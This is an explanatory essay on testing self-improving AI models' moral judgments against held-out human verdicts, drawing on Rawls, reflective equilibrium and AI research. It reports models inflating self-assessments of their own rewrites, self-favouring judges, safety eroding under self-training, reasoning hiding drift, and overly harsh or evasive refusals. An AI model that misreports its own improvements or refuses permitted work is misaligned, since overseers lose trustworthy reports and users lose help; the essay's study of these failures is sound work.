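# Held-out human moral judgments as a test of self-improving AI ethics

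## What is a held-out set of moral judgments for?

A held-out set of moral judgments is a collection of moral cases, and people's verdicts on them, that the developers of an AI model keep out of everything the model learns from. After the model changes, the developers give it the cases and count how often its verdicts match the human ones. This check matters most when a model helps revise its own moral views, because fewer people are then watching each step.

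The models here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a model to predict the text in an enormous body of writing (pretraining). Then they train it further, either on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) or by rewarding answers that score well (reinforcement learning). The examples and scores used to come mostly from people, but models now produce more and more of them.

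### One turn of the loop

A self-improving loop repeatedly uses a model's own critiques, arguments or ratings to train its next version. For moral questions, developers could give the model a few thousand short cases to answer. They then ask it to criticise each answer against a written principle and use the criticism to write a better answer. Fine-tuning the model on the rewritten answers produces a new version, called a revision, which answers the next batch of cases.

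Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed an early, related method at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and described it in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted a model that would turn down harmful requests, trained without any human labels for harmful answers. They started from a model trained only to be helpful. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. When told to identify what was harmful in that reply, it wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When told to rewrite the reply, it advised against hacking the wifi. Bai and colleagues had the model write four such revisions for each of 182,831 requests, each time using one of 16 principles picked at random, and fine-tuned a model on the results. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one, and those choices supplied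 the reward for reinforcement learning.

They went through these stages once. A self-improving loop keeps going, so whatever one version gets wrong becomes teaching material for the next.

### Why the loop's own approval is not enough

Suppose the model starts with the mistaken view that a lie does no harm if nobody finds out. Given a case about a well-hidden lie, it excuses the liar. When it criticizes its answer, it looks for harm and, because of that view, finds none. Its rewritten answer states the view more clearly, and training reinforces it. Approval rises at every step, but it would have risen just the same if the view had been correct, so the rise is no evidence either way. Drift, used here to mean a change in a model's moral verdicts that is not an improvement, can therefore look identical to improvement from inside the loop.

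*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) makes this point mathematically. It treats a closed loop as a chain in which each new state depends only on data sampled from the current state. Given the current state, the next one is statistically independent of any outside standard, so nothing corrects the system if it drifts. Real loops are rarely that closed. The 16 principles of Bai and colleagues, for instance, came from people. But a model can misapply the principles it is given. Bai and colleagues found that their model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, although the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. With too much training, the model became overly harsh or responded to most hostile prompts by telling people they were valued and cared for. To evaluate their method, the researchers relied on crowdworkers rather than the model, collecting more than 18,000 human comparisons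 between versions.

A model judging its own work also has known biases. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites a finding by Panickssery and colleagues that language models can recognise their own writing, and that the better they recognise it, the more they favour it. According to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), training on self-assigned rewards amplifies this preference. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) points to evidence that both model judges and people prefer convincing answers to correct ones. This is a reason for a moral test to compare verdicts and to be cautious about comparing essays.

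A model's approval of its own changes can be poor evidence that they are improvements. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model tried out its rewrite and then kept it, discarded it or stopped. OpenAI's GPT-4o kept 243 of the 252 rewrites it drafted, and it described one as a "remarkable evolution" when it had mostly swapped adjectives and section labels. Stroganov took a sample of the rewrites that models had kept as improvements, generated answers under the old and new instructions, and had a judge choose between them blind, in both orders. For GPT-4o, the choice flipped with the order in all 20 comparisons, so there was no detectable difference. For GPT-5.1, the new answers were worse in 8 of 18 comparisons and better in 3. For Claude Opus 4.5, they were better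 in 7 of 10, so self-approval is sometimes informative. However, the judge was always the same model that had written the instructions, so even the wins are weak evidence. Most of the questions were also everyday requests with no moral problem in them.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried something much closer to a moral loop at Google DeepMind. They had a small model argue dilemmas from classic novels and judge its own arguments against one another, and they rewarded the winners. The model was a decent judge. When it reached a settled choice between arguments written by people, it picked the one human raters preferred 78.5% of the time. After training, its verdicts on ambiguous cases were steadier, flipping in 6.6% of pairs when the researchers reversed the order of the options, down from 14.3%. But on a test of fables that were not used in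 training, the share of morals it identified correctly fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The drop is small and the researchers ran each training set-up only once, but nobody would have suspected a decline from the steadier verdicts alone.

Convergence also doesn't show that a model's moral judgments are right. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that when they repeatedly told models to correct themselves on moral matters, the models' uncertainty fell and their performance levelled off. They consider this desirable, and for engineering purposes it probably is, but a model can settle on a mistake as firmly as on a correct judgment.

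### Training, validation and test sets

Machine learning researchers faced the general form of this problem long before people worried about the ethics of chatbots. For example, a firm might have 10,000 emails that its staff have sorted into spam and ordinary mail, and train a spam filter on 8,000 of them, called the training set. A flexible enough filter can get all 8,000 right by learning coincidences, such as that every message mentioning both a discount and a Tuesday was spam. Learning quirks like this, which won't recur in future mail, is called overfitting. Because of it, the filter's score on the training set is close to useless for predicting how well it will sort new emails.

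So the firm keeps back 1,000 emails as a validation set. It builds twenty versions of the filter, some simpler than others, scores each on the validation set, and keeps the best, which gets, say, 96%. That figure is also a little too high, because the best of the twenty won partly by luck. The last 1,000 emails are the test set. The firm scores the chosen filter on them once and gets 94%, which is the figure to believe. If the firm then adjusts the filter and scores it on the same emails again, they become a second validation set and it no longer has a test set.

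A set's role depends on how people use its scores. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes a recent experiment by fellows at Anthropic in which AI agents searched for training methods to fix faults such as deception. The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks for each fault, while the researchers kept one further benchmark hidden from them. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to pick which method to carry forward, so they reclassified it as a validation set for that choice. For the test, they used a separate audit that had played no part in any selection.

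Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied systems that keep a change whenever it scores better on a small evaluation set. Gains on that set tended to be larger than gains on fresh items. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 items not used for selection removed this bias on average, although any single estimate could still be off by about 6 percentage points.

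A model can overfit to moral cases much as the filter overfits to emails. If the liar is in the wrong in every training case, the model may learn only to condemn liars.

### The proposal, with numbers

To apply this procedure to ethics, people write a set of moral cases before the loop starts and collect considered judgments on them, meaning verdicts from people who know the facts, have had time to think, feel confident and have no personal stake. The recorded verdict on each case is its label. Nobody trains the model on the cases or the labels. Whenever the loop produces a revision, the developers test it on every case and calculate its agreement score, the share of cases on which its verdict matches the label. They then accept the revision, reject it and return to the previous version, or investigate by reading the changed verdicts before deciding. They would do well to settle beforehand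 which scores lead to which decision, because it is easy to explain away a fall in the score after seeing it.

A set used to choose which versions of the model to keep is, strictly speaking, a validation set. Anyone who wants to make a claim about the final model also needs a test set.

Parts of this proposal already exist. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), for example, has models label moral cases without human supervision and scores the results against Norm Bank and ETHICS, two benchmarks of moral judgment. The proposal would also withhold the human judgments from the system and repeat the test in every round of self-improvement.

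In an invented example, there are 1,000 held-out cases. Each is a short story about something a person did, followed by a yes-or-no question about whether it was wrong. A panel judges each case, and the majority verdict becomes the label. The starting model's answers match the label on 850 cases. After one turn of the loop, the revised model's answers match on 868.

| | Revision agrees with the panel | Revision disagrees | Total |
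|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model agrees | 808 | 42 | 850 |
| Starting model disagrees | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 868 | 132 | 1,000 |

The agreement score rose from 85.0% to 86.8%, a net gain of 18 cases. The model changed its verdict on 102 cases, of which 60 moved into agreement and 42 moved out of it.

The 18 could reflect moral improvement. One of the 60 cases, for example, might be about a hospital porter who, out of worry, reads a friend's medical file without telling her. The starting model judged this harmless and excused him, but the panel thought he did wrong, and the revised model's judgment now matches the panel's. Perhaps the model now gives weight to the friend's say over her own records, which would be an improvement if the panel is right.

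Or the model may only have become better at predicting panels, having learned that they dislike anything done "without telling her". Its score would be the same in both cases. A variant of the story could distinguish them, in which the friend gave permission last week and the porter again looks without telling her. A model that has understood the point about consent should now excuse him, but one that has only learned the phrase may well not. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) describes a wider dispute of this kind, in which critics hold that current evaluations show at most moral performance, not moral competence. The paper is more optimistic, and its re-examination of one large evaluation shows that a mismatch with the human standard is sometimes due to a fault in the standard. The human-written marking schemes failed to credit some reasonable lines of thought in the models' answers,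 and schemes written by models contained at least 2.26 times as many distinct moral considerations.

Another possibility is that the answers leaked. The porter's story may resemble one that people argued over on a web page in the pretraining data, and rounds of self-criticism may have made the model more likely to reproduce the answer it learned there.

The remaining candidate is chance, since models do not always answer the same question the same way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which an unchanged version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. At those rates, 28 to 70 of the 1,000 verdicts would change without any revision.

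These explanations can also be true together, each for some of the 60 cases.

### An alarm and a measure of progress

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how developers use the held-out set. They can use it as an alarm, to detect when a revision is grossly worse, or as a measure of progress, to show that a revision is better. Using it as an alarm is much easier to justify.

Self-training can make models less safe, which gives an alarm something to detect. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), the rates at which three models refused requests fell from 96–99% to around 70–75% over 500 steps of self-training under two different algorithms. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also found that safety declined after self-training in every model it examined. Both papers measure safe behaviour, not moral judgment, but a fall of similar size in the example would take the model from 850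 agreements with the panel to about 600. That would be worrying even if the panel is sometimes wrong, because 250 new disagreements with careful people after some self-training are probably not all improvements in the model's moral judgment.

Developers need evidence that the alarm would go off. Kaplan borrows the method from the calibration of laboratory scales. In the example, the developers would first run the 1,000 cases twice on the same model to see how much the results differ when nothing has changed. Then they would deliberately spoil copies of the model by training them on increasing amounts of bad advice, and note the amount at which the score moves. From this they could say how much a model might deteriorate without setting off the alarm.

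When Kaplan did this with two small open models and harmful medical advice, the damage was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour, and a single overall score would have missed it. The same could happen with the 868. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cases concern the treatment of prisoners, and 40 of the 42 lost verdicts are among them. The model would have become terrible at judging those cases even though its total had gone up. Kaplan also found that a model that reasons step by step before it answers gave answers that looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice, even when as much as three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With the reasoning switched off, the shift was plain and grew with the share of harmful advice. A moral alarm should therefore test the model with reasoning on and with it off.

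To measure progress, the developers also have to rule out leakage and chance, and they have to trust the labels on the cases where the model's verdict changed. Suppose the panel was wrong about 10 of the 60 cases that the revision gained. The model went from right to wrong on those ten, so the true count is 50 changes for the better and 52 for the worse, and the apparent gain of 18 cases was a loss of 2. If the score had fallen by 250 cases, ten wrong labels would hardly matter.

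Labels also depend on the instructions raters receive. In one of Bai and colleagues' comparisons, the harmlessness scores of a model trained on human feedback fell late in training. The researchers suspected that the model had become more evasive, and that crowdworkers penalised this because they had been told to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones. Earlier instructions had asked crowdworkers only to choose the less harmful reply, which probably favoured evasion.

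If the set is used as an alarm, a score of 868 gives no reason to reject the revision, provided someone has looked at where the 42 losses fall. If it is used to measure progress, the score is a reason to start reading the 102 changed cases. The 42 losses deserve as much attention as the 60 gains, because a revision loses a point wherever its judgment becomes better than the panel's.

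## Why should considered judgments count as evidence of moral improvement?

An agreement score is no more trustworthy than the labels behind it, and the labels are people's opinions. Many calm, confident people once thought slavery was acceptable. Anyone who treats agreement with the panel as evidence of moral improvement therefore needs a reason to think that its members, asked in this way, tend to get moral questions right.

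In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the philosopher John Rawls looks for a reasonable way to decide whose interests should win when people's interests conflict. He models it on inductive logic, the study of how strongly evidence supports a theory. He first picks out the people worth asking, then the judgments of theirs worth using. He then looks for principles that fit those judgments and puts the principles through four tests.

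### Who judges, and under what conditions

Rawls calls the people worth asking "competent judges." They need only normal intelligence, because he assumes that ordinary people have moral insight too. They know as much about the world as an average person, and they know the facts of the case. They are reasonable, meaning they follow evidence, look for reasons on both sides, stay willing to reconsider and try to allow for their own prejudices. They also have what he calls sympathetic knowledge. They know from experience, or can imagine, what each of the conflicting interests means to the person who has it, and they weigh each one as carefully as if it were their own.

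Rawls deliberately left moral beliefs out of his list of what makes a judge competent. He wanted to argue that a principle gains support when competent judges' decisions match it. If he had counted people as competent only when they accepted the principle, his argument would have been circular. A company that recruits raters because they share its published values makes this mistake. We would expect those raters to agree with a model trained on the same values, so their agreement wouldn't be evidence of moral improvement.

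Rawls then sets seven conditions on the judgments:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
2. The judge has nothing personal to gain from the decision.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one, and preferably an ordinary case that isn't especially hard.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
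5. The judge feels certain of the verdict.
6. The verdict is stable, meaning that competent judges have reached the same one in similar cases at other times and places.
7. The judge did not reach the verdict by consciously and systematically applying an ethical principle.

Most of these conditions have an obvious purpose. Fear and partiality distort judgment, a verdict given in ignorance of the facts is right only by luck, and Rawls sees no reason to be confident in a verdict on which competent people disagree. Developers who ask raters only for knowledge, time to think, confidence and no personal stake omit three conditions. Dropping the requirement of a real case affects which cases go into the test set, and dropping the requirement of stability affects how to score disputed cases. Dropping the ban on reaching verdicts by applying principles can make the whole test circular.

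### How a test becomes circular

Rawls hoped to justify principles by showing that good judgments already follow them. If the judges had used a principle to reach their verdicts, the verdicts would fit it anyway, so the fit would not support the principle. Rawls still lets judges investigate at length, think through the consequences of each decision and even rely on an everyday rule such as keeping promises.

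Suppose a developer tells its raters to apply a written principle, that it is wrong to look at someone's private information without their consent, and the model uses the same principle to criticise and revise its answers. The raters condemn a hospital porter who reads his friend's medical file, the revised model condemns him too, and the score goes up. The higher score shows only that the raters and the model can apply the same principle. Now suppose the friend is unconscious and the porter needs to find out what she is allergic to. Following the principle, the raters and the model condemn him again, so both are wrong and the score still goes up. Written guidelines are a common way to make raters agree with one another, so a developer who wants stable labels can easily cause this problem.

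People can't always tell what guided their judgment, and Rawls asks only that introspection should not reveal a principle at work. The course notes *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007) point out that he dropped this condition in later versions of his method. A philosopher who means to reconsider principles and judgments together can perhaps do without it, but developers still need it if they use the judgments as a fixed test.

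The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a related rule from later work by the philosopher Norman Daniels. If a background theory is used to support a moral principle, the theory must rest on judgments other than the ones that already support the principle. Suppose someone believes that nobody should be very badly off, and defends this with the theory that nobody is responsible for their own choices. If they hold the theory only because they already felt that nobody should be very badly off, it adds no support. One critic complained that the rule encourages people to hold back some judgments from supporting the principle so that they can use them to support the theory, or the reverse. Defenders deny that the rule permits this, but developers should hold judgments back in this way for a held-out test.

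### The four tests of a principle

Rawls calls the step between the judgments and the tests explication. An explication is a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them intelligently and consistently to the same verdicts as the judges in each case. He wants as few principles as possible, because a separate principle for every case would achieve nothing.

Rawls's first test of a principle is how well it fits the considered judgments. He expects individual quirks to cancel out when there are many judges and a wide variety of cases. The second test is whether competent judges come to accept the principle after open discussion, once each has compared it with their own judgments. The third is whether the principle produces acceptable answers in disputed cases and in difficult new ones. His example is punishment, a long-standing puzzle that a good principle might settle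 to nearly everyone's satisfaction. He compares this third test to asking a scientific theory to predict facts that nobody knew when the theory was proposed.

In the fourth test, the principle conflicts with some of the judgments, and the judges decide that those judgments were mistaken. People often blame someone for character traits that person could not have changed even if they had chosen to. Rawls says that people frequently withdraw the blame when someone points out that it breaks a rule they find reasonable. He would also like an explanation of the error, such as a false belief about the facts or a narrow bias.

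A held-out test resembles Rawls's test on new and disputed cases, since both test a view on cases that played no part in forming it. But Rawls's judges see what the principle implies and discuss it before saying whether they can accept it. A held-out panel gives its verdicts before anyone knows the model's, so a persuasive model can't influence them. The held-out test leaves out the hardest cases, though, because there is no agreed verdict to hold out where people are puzzled or divided. It can therefore show whether a model extends settled judgments to new cases, but not whether the model would settle an open question.

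Judges may withdraw a verdict, which also limits what the score can mean. Rawls would have them compare the principle with their verdict and ask which now seems wrong, a step that might also reveal improvements beyond the panel's present views. Scoring against fixed labels omits this step, so a revised model that arrived at the rule about unchangeable traits before the panel did would lose a point on every case where the panel blamed someone for such a trait.

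Rawls defends the procedure by returning to inductive logic. Nobody can prove from the outside that the standards for weighing scientific evidence are correct. We find them by studying which conclusions careful investigators consider credible, stating rules that fit, and seeing whether the rules help with new puzzles. He thinks anyone who accepts this for science shouldn't demand more of ethics, provided that people have a capacity to know right from wrong as they have one to know true from false. Vaccines and working bridges are evidence of the capacity behind science, but the evidence of a moral capacity would have to be the principles established in ethics, which is a weaker sign.

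### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls later developed the idea that principles and judgments can correct each other into a method called reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with considered judgments, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises whichever seems weaker until the two agree. In the narrow version, the judgments change only slightly. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them and any relevant psychology or economics, and may give up any of the initial judgments.

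A loop in which a model revises its verdicts to fit principles is rather like reflective equilibrium with no person involved. A standing worry about reflective equilibrium is that it can produce beliefs that fit together but are false. *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* summarises Michael DePaul's argument that someone with strange enough starting beliefs, and strange enough ideas about how to resolve conflicts, could end up accepting almost anything. As a safeguard, Catherine Elgin gives initial judgments some weight against whatever comes later, which ties the process to something outside itself. Held-out human labels could provide a similar outside check on the model's loop.

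Held-out human judgments would serve as evidence more rigidly than Elgin or Rawls intended, because their labels stay fixed for as long as the developers use the set, whereas even firm convictions are open to revision in wide reflective equilibrium.

### Moral overfitting

In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers argues that moral philosophers can make the same mistake as the designers of an over-flexible spam filter. Powers describes much of their work as building moral models, which predict a moral verdict from plain facts about a case, such as who promised what to whom. A moral law, by contrast, would help make the act right or wrong. Suppose someone thinks the right act is the one that actually has the best results. They can't see the future, so they use the rule "do what you expect to have the best results" to predict which act that is. The rule is their model, and it can be useful without being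 the law. A language model that reads a case and returns a verdict also meets the definition of a moral model, though Powers is not writing about AI.

Overfitting happens when someone keeps adding clauses to a moral model so that it matches every verdict they have. Powers takes an example from Kant, who held that we must treat every person as an end and never merely as a means. That principle makes no exception for wives, but Kant accepted the superiority of husbands. The people around him saw nothing wrong with unequal marriage, and matching their verdict requires adding a special clause about husbands. The clause then produces more errors, because it implies that unequal incomes and an unequal public life are acceptable too. Powers offers this as a description of the model and makes no claim about how Kant reasoned.

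Such clauses are arbitrary, and a model that can always add another will fit any verdicts, including mistaken ones, and tend to predict new cases badly. Powers suspects that present-day ethics constantly runs this risk, because philosophers invent a case, dislike what their principle implies about it, and amend the principle. The index of one recent book by Frances Kamm lists 25 separate cases under "trolley problem", many with variations.

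Among possible remedies, Powers doubts that a held-out sample suits ethics, because it is unclear how to choose which cases to hold back and whether there are enough good ones to spare. Simplicity can break a tie between otherwise equal models, but can do little more. A vote among moral models won't help, because their disagreements are what people want to resolve. Advising people to fit only the correct verdicts amounts to telling them to be better at ethics.

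Powers thinks philosophers should revise a model mainly in response to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. The rule "harm one to save many" generates the case of diverting a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, and the case of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. It doesn't obviously generate Kamm's variant, in which a deadly tractor is also heading for the five, and the diverted trolley hits someone whose body stops the tractor. If a model gives an odd answer to that case, the case may be a poor test rather than a reason to revise the model.

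The worry about supply is less serious for AI developers than for philosophers, since a company can pay for a thousand new cases. But however many cases a held-out set contains, it can't reveal an error that its verdicts share with the training verdicts. In the Kant example, if someone had held out a sample of verdicts from Kant's neighbours, the neighbours would have approved of unequal marriage in those cases too, so the model with the special clause would have scored higher than the model without it.

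Powers distinguishes predicting moral verdicts from knowing whether they are right. A forecaster can check a prediction of clouds by looking at the sky, but we have no comparable way to check whether it was right to divert the trolley. In a footnote, Powers admits that it's unclear how, or perhaps even whether, we can know that a moral model's predictions match the moral facts, and sets the matter aside. Avoiding overfitting makes a model better at predicting verdicts of the kind it learned from, but it doesn't establish that those verdicts are right.

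### Noisy verdicts favour simple principles

The economist Robin Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, had already compared ethics to curve-fitting. He treats intuitions about particular cases as points on a graph, a set of principles as a curve through them, and the gaps between the points and the curve as errors in the intuitions. To choose between curves, one multiplies each curve's prior (how plausible it was before seeing the points) by its likelihood (how probable the points would be if the curve were true).

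The more error we expect in the verdicts, the less reason we have to add exceptions to a principle to match them. Suppose a simple principle matches 17 of 20 verdicts, a version with three exceptions matches all 20, and each verdict has an independent chance *e* of being mistaken. The verdicts then have probability (1 − *e*)¹⁷*e*³ if the simple principle is true and (1 − *e*)²⁰ if the complicated one is, so they favour the complicated one by a factor of ((1 − *e*)/*e*)³. Suppose also that the simple principle seemed 100 times as plausible before anyone looked at the verdicts. If 5% of verdicts are mistaken, the factor is 19³, or 6,859, and the complicated principle becomes about 69 times as probable as the simple one. If 25% are mistaken, the factor is only 27, and the simple principle is still nearly four times as probable as the complicated one.

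The calculation assumes that mistakes are random. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more worrying, because a model can learn them, whereas it can match random mistakes on unseen cases only by luck. Hanson names two signs of patterned mistakes. One is an accidental origin, so that people would feel differently if their history had gone slightly differently. The other is a hidden bias towards oneself or one's own group, as when slaveholders sincerely believed that slaves needed protection from freedom. He argues that intuitions about health care show both signs, because care for the sick evolved partly as a way to show loyalty to allies. That account is speculative, and he concedes that no overall account of the evolution of health care is widely accepted, but his advice is useful without it. Where a whole region of judgments is suspect, he would fit principles to the judgments outside it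 and then apply them to the judgments inside it. If a panel came entirely from one country, for instance, its verdicts on what that country owes to foreigners would deserve less weight than its verdicts on lying.

### The charge of received opinion

Peter Singer, Richard Brandt and R. M. Hare all distrusted moral intuitions far more than Hanson does. Their case has two main premises. The first is that fitting a set of judgments supports a principle only if the judgments have some credibility of their own. Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think they do, since a person's initial confidence in a belief need not match its credibility. The second is that the sources of moral judgments would have made people confident in them whether or not they were true. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Singer lists among these sources discarded religions, warped views of sex and customs that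 once helped groups survive. Brandt and Hare similarly worried that considered judgments may rest on prejudice. If both premises hold, a match with the panel shows only that a model has picked up received opinion.

Singer later gave the example that most people object to pushing the man off the footbridge but not to diverting the trolley. He thinks this is because people could already kill by pushing a million years ago, while throwing a switch is too recent to have shaped our emotions, and he sees no moral importance in that difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' verdicts, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Rawls's conditions offer limited protection against such influences, because a judge who is informed, disinterested and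 certain can still have a prejudice that everyone around them shares.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium usually dispute the first premise. They hold that justification comes from the long process of comparison and revision, so the starting judgments need no special standing. Daniels adds that moral judgments are unlike observation reports, because we readily give reasons for them and defend them with theory. This may be a good defence of the philosophical method, but developers can't use it to defend a held-out test, because the test uses only the verdicts and not the reasons, and so treats judgments as observation reports.

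The labels therefore need some credibility, though perhaps not much. In the thousand-case example, 60 verdicts moved towards the panel and 42 moved away from it. Suppose the panel is right in a fraction *p* of such cases, whichever way the model moved. The expected number of improved verdicts is then 60*p* + 42(1 − *p*), and the expected surplus of improved verdicts over worsened ones is 18(2*p* − 1). If *p* is 0.8, the surplus is about 11. If *p* is 0.5, it is zero. Below 0.5 it is negative, so a rising score would suggest that the model's verdicts are getting worse. The panel therefore only has to be right more often than not, but it has to be so on the cases where the model's verdict changed, which are probably harder than average.

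Singer's argument defeats this modest claim only if careful people do no better than a coin toss on those cases. That might be true of sexual morality in many past societies, but it is much less plausible for cruelty or broken promises. People who accept the argument for one kind of case can remove the labels for those cases, or correct them as reflective equilibrium allows, and keep the rest.

### Doing without verdicts

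Singer's more radical proposal, as Edward (2023) summarises it, is that a philosopher should start from self-evident propositions and deduce a theory from them. If the reasoning is correct, it doesn't matter how many intuitions the theory conflicts with. On this view, nobody should fit a theory to people's moral judgments, and a held-out test could do harm because developers might reject a model that had correctly reached an unpopular conclusion.

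Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, replies that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to appeal to human judgment somewhere. Calling a proposition self-evident is also a judgment, and philosophers have disagreed about which propositions are. Powers finds it extreme to give up intuitive verdicts altogether, because most ethicists would then have no way to check their models' predictions. These replies show that the critics also depend on judgments, though more general ones, but they don't prove that verdicts about cases are good evidence.

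Developers also have reason to be cautious about pure deduction because a machine would be doing it. When a model's long argument reaches a conclusion that almost no careful person accepts, a mistake in the argument is usually the more likely explanation. That is a reason to check the argument closely before adopting its conclusion, but it doesn't justify dismissing the argument unread.

### Benchmarks without ground truth

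The objections so far allow that moral judgments can be correct. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that AI researchers are not entitled to assume this, and that benchmarking ethics is impossible. A benchmark combines a dataset with a way of scoring performance on it. To measure whether a system's decisions are ethical, it would need a ground truth, a set of correct answers to compare with the system's. Its makers therefore assume that moral facts exist and that people can know them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, and if there are no moral facts, the benchmark has nothing to measure.

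They add that human verdicts are a poor substitute. Their main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, for example the young or the elderly, or pedestrians or passengers. The answers record what some people say, on average. Concluding from them that a car ought to act the same way derives an "ought" from an "is". LaCroix has also argued that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design, which makes them poorly suited to supplying an answer key.

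The Moral Machine answers would fail several of Rawls's conditions. The crashes are hypothetical, the choices are meant to be hard, and respondents don't hear from the people involved. Rawls's method also needs the premise that informed, impartial and sympathetic people are more likely than others to judge correctly. One can reject that premise, but an argument that includes it doesn't commit the fallacy of inferring what is right directly from what people say.

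LaCroix and Luccioni claim more than their point about moral facts supports. If we don't know whether there is a ground truth, then we don't know whether an ethics benchmark is possible, but that doesn't show it is impossible. Their second argument is meant to hold even if moral facts exist. The world contains endless rare situations, no dataset can cover them all, and in ethics a rare failure may be terrible. That's a good reason not to treat a high score as a guarantee. But benchmarks for medical diagnosis have the same problem, and they can still estimate how often a system errs on cases like those in the sample.

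These replies don't undermine their positive suggestion, which is that researchers talk about values instead of ethics and state whose values they mean. Developers lose nothing by following it. The statement "The revision agreed with this panel on 868 of 1,000 cases" is true whatever the nature of morality, whereas no one could support the claim that "the revision is 86.8% ethical."

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify another kind of missing ground truth. They separate predicting what judgments a population would make about a question from applying a moral theory to it, which means validly deriving a verdict from the theory's principles and the relevant features of the case. A model can do either without the other, and most existing tests measure only prediction. An agreement score would do the same, partly because a considered judgment in Rawls's sense states a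 preference between interests without giving reasons for it. Kierans and colleagues want experts in several ethical traditions to build datasets of correctly applied principles. Such data could show that a model reasons well as a utilitarian or as a Kantian, but not which of the two it should be.

### What the score means with and without moral facts

A moral realist believes that there are moral facts which don't depend on what anyone thinks. For a realist, the score is evidence about those facts only to the extent that the panel's judgments track them, and nobody has been able to check the panel against a better measure. The most serious risk for a realist is an error that everybody shares.

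Anti-realists deny that there are such facts, and they interpret the score in different ways. Emotivists think that moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false. They would take the score to measure how closely the attitudes expressed in a model's answers resemble those of informed and impartial people. They can call a closer resemblance an improvement, but this would also express an attitude. Error theorists think that moral statements are meant to state facts but are all false. They would have to say that a model with a perfect score had reproduced a shared mistake, though possibly a useful one.

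Rawls doesn't fit neatly into any of these positions. In 1951 he held that the objectivity of ethics depends on whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding moral questions. His method was the same whether judgments came from perceiving special moral qualities or from emotions with social causes. He later described reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. A stronger view is that correct principles just are the ones competent judges would accept after full reflection. The labels would then be an early sample of the standard itself, taken before the judges had finished reflecting. Someone who believes this has less reason than a realist to fear that a whole panel of reflective people is mistaken, but more reason to care who is on it, because different people might have set a different standard.

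The disagreement matters less when developers use the held-out judgments only to detect whether a model's ethics are getting worse, because an emotivist would also want to know if a model had begun to excuse cruelty.

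## Which cases should be held out?

The meaning of an agreement score depends on which cases the developers withhold, because a panel's verdicts are more credible on some kinds of case than on others. It also depends on how closely those cases resemble the training cases in the self-improvement loop, since a model can give the right verdict on a new case just by having trained on one almost like it.

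### Ways of dividing the cases

A case family is a group of cases that share a plot or principle and differ in a few morally relevant details. Suppose a developer writes a family of twelve cases about a broken promise. In every case, Maya has promised to drive her neighbour to hospital and doesn't turn up. She stays at home to watch a film, takes an extra shift for the money, or stops to help an injured cyclist. She either phones ahead or doesn't. The neighbour misses either a routine check-up or an operation he has waited a year for. The twelve cases cover every combination of these details.

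The developer has many families like this one and wants to use 80% of the cases in the loop and hold out 20%. If she draws them at random, about 93% of the families will have members on both sides. The held-out cases might include the one where Maya helps the cyclist and phones ahead, but her neighbour misses the operation as a result. The loop will probably have trained the model on the same story with a check-up in place of the operation, and the model can reuse its verdict from that case. A family split puts all twelve cases on the same side. If that is the held-out side, the loop may have trained the model on promises to return a ladder or keep a secret, but never on Maya and her neighbour. The model then has to apply what it learned from other promises, which machine learning researchers call transfer.

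| Split | What the developer holds out | What a good score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Two or three of Maya's twelve cases | The model can handle small changes to stories it has trained on |
| By family | All twelve | The model can apply what it learned from other promises to a new story |
| By topic | Every case about promises | Training on theft, cruelty and so on has not spoiled the model's judgment of promises |
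| By principle | Every case, on any topic, that turns on whether someone gave fair warning | The model can weigh a consideration that the loop never practised |
| By difficulty | The cases that people or models find hardest | The model can go from easy cases to harder ones |

Whichever split they use, developers should compare the revised model with the starting model on the same cases. A low score on a withheld topic may only mean that the topic is difficult, but a clear drop from the starting model's score suggests that the loop did damage. Topic splits are particularly good at catching side effects. If a loop trains only on honesty and the revised model also becomes harsher towards prisoners, testing it on honesty cases won't reveal the change. A withheld topic is new only to the loop, though, since pretraining will have covered nearly everything people write about.

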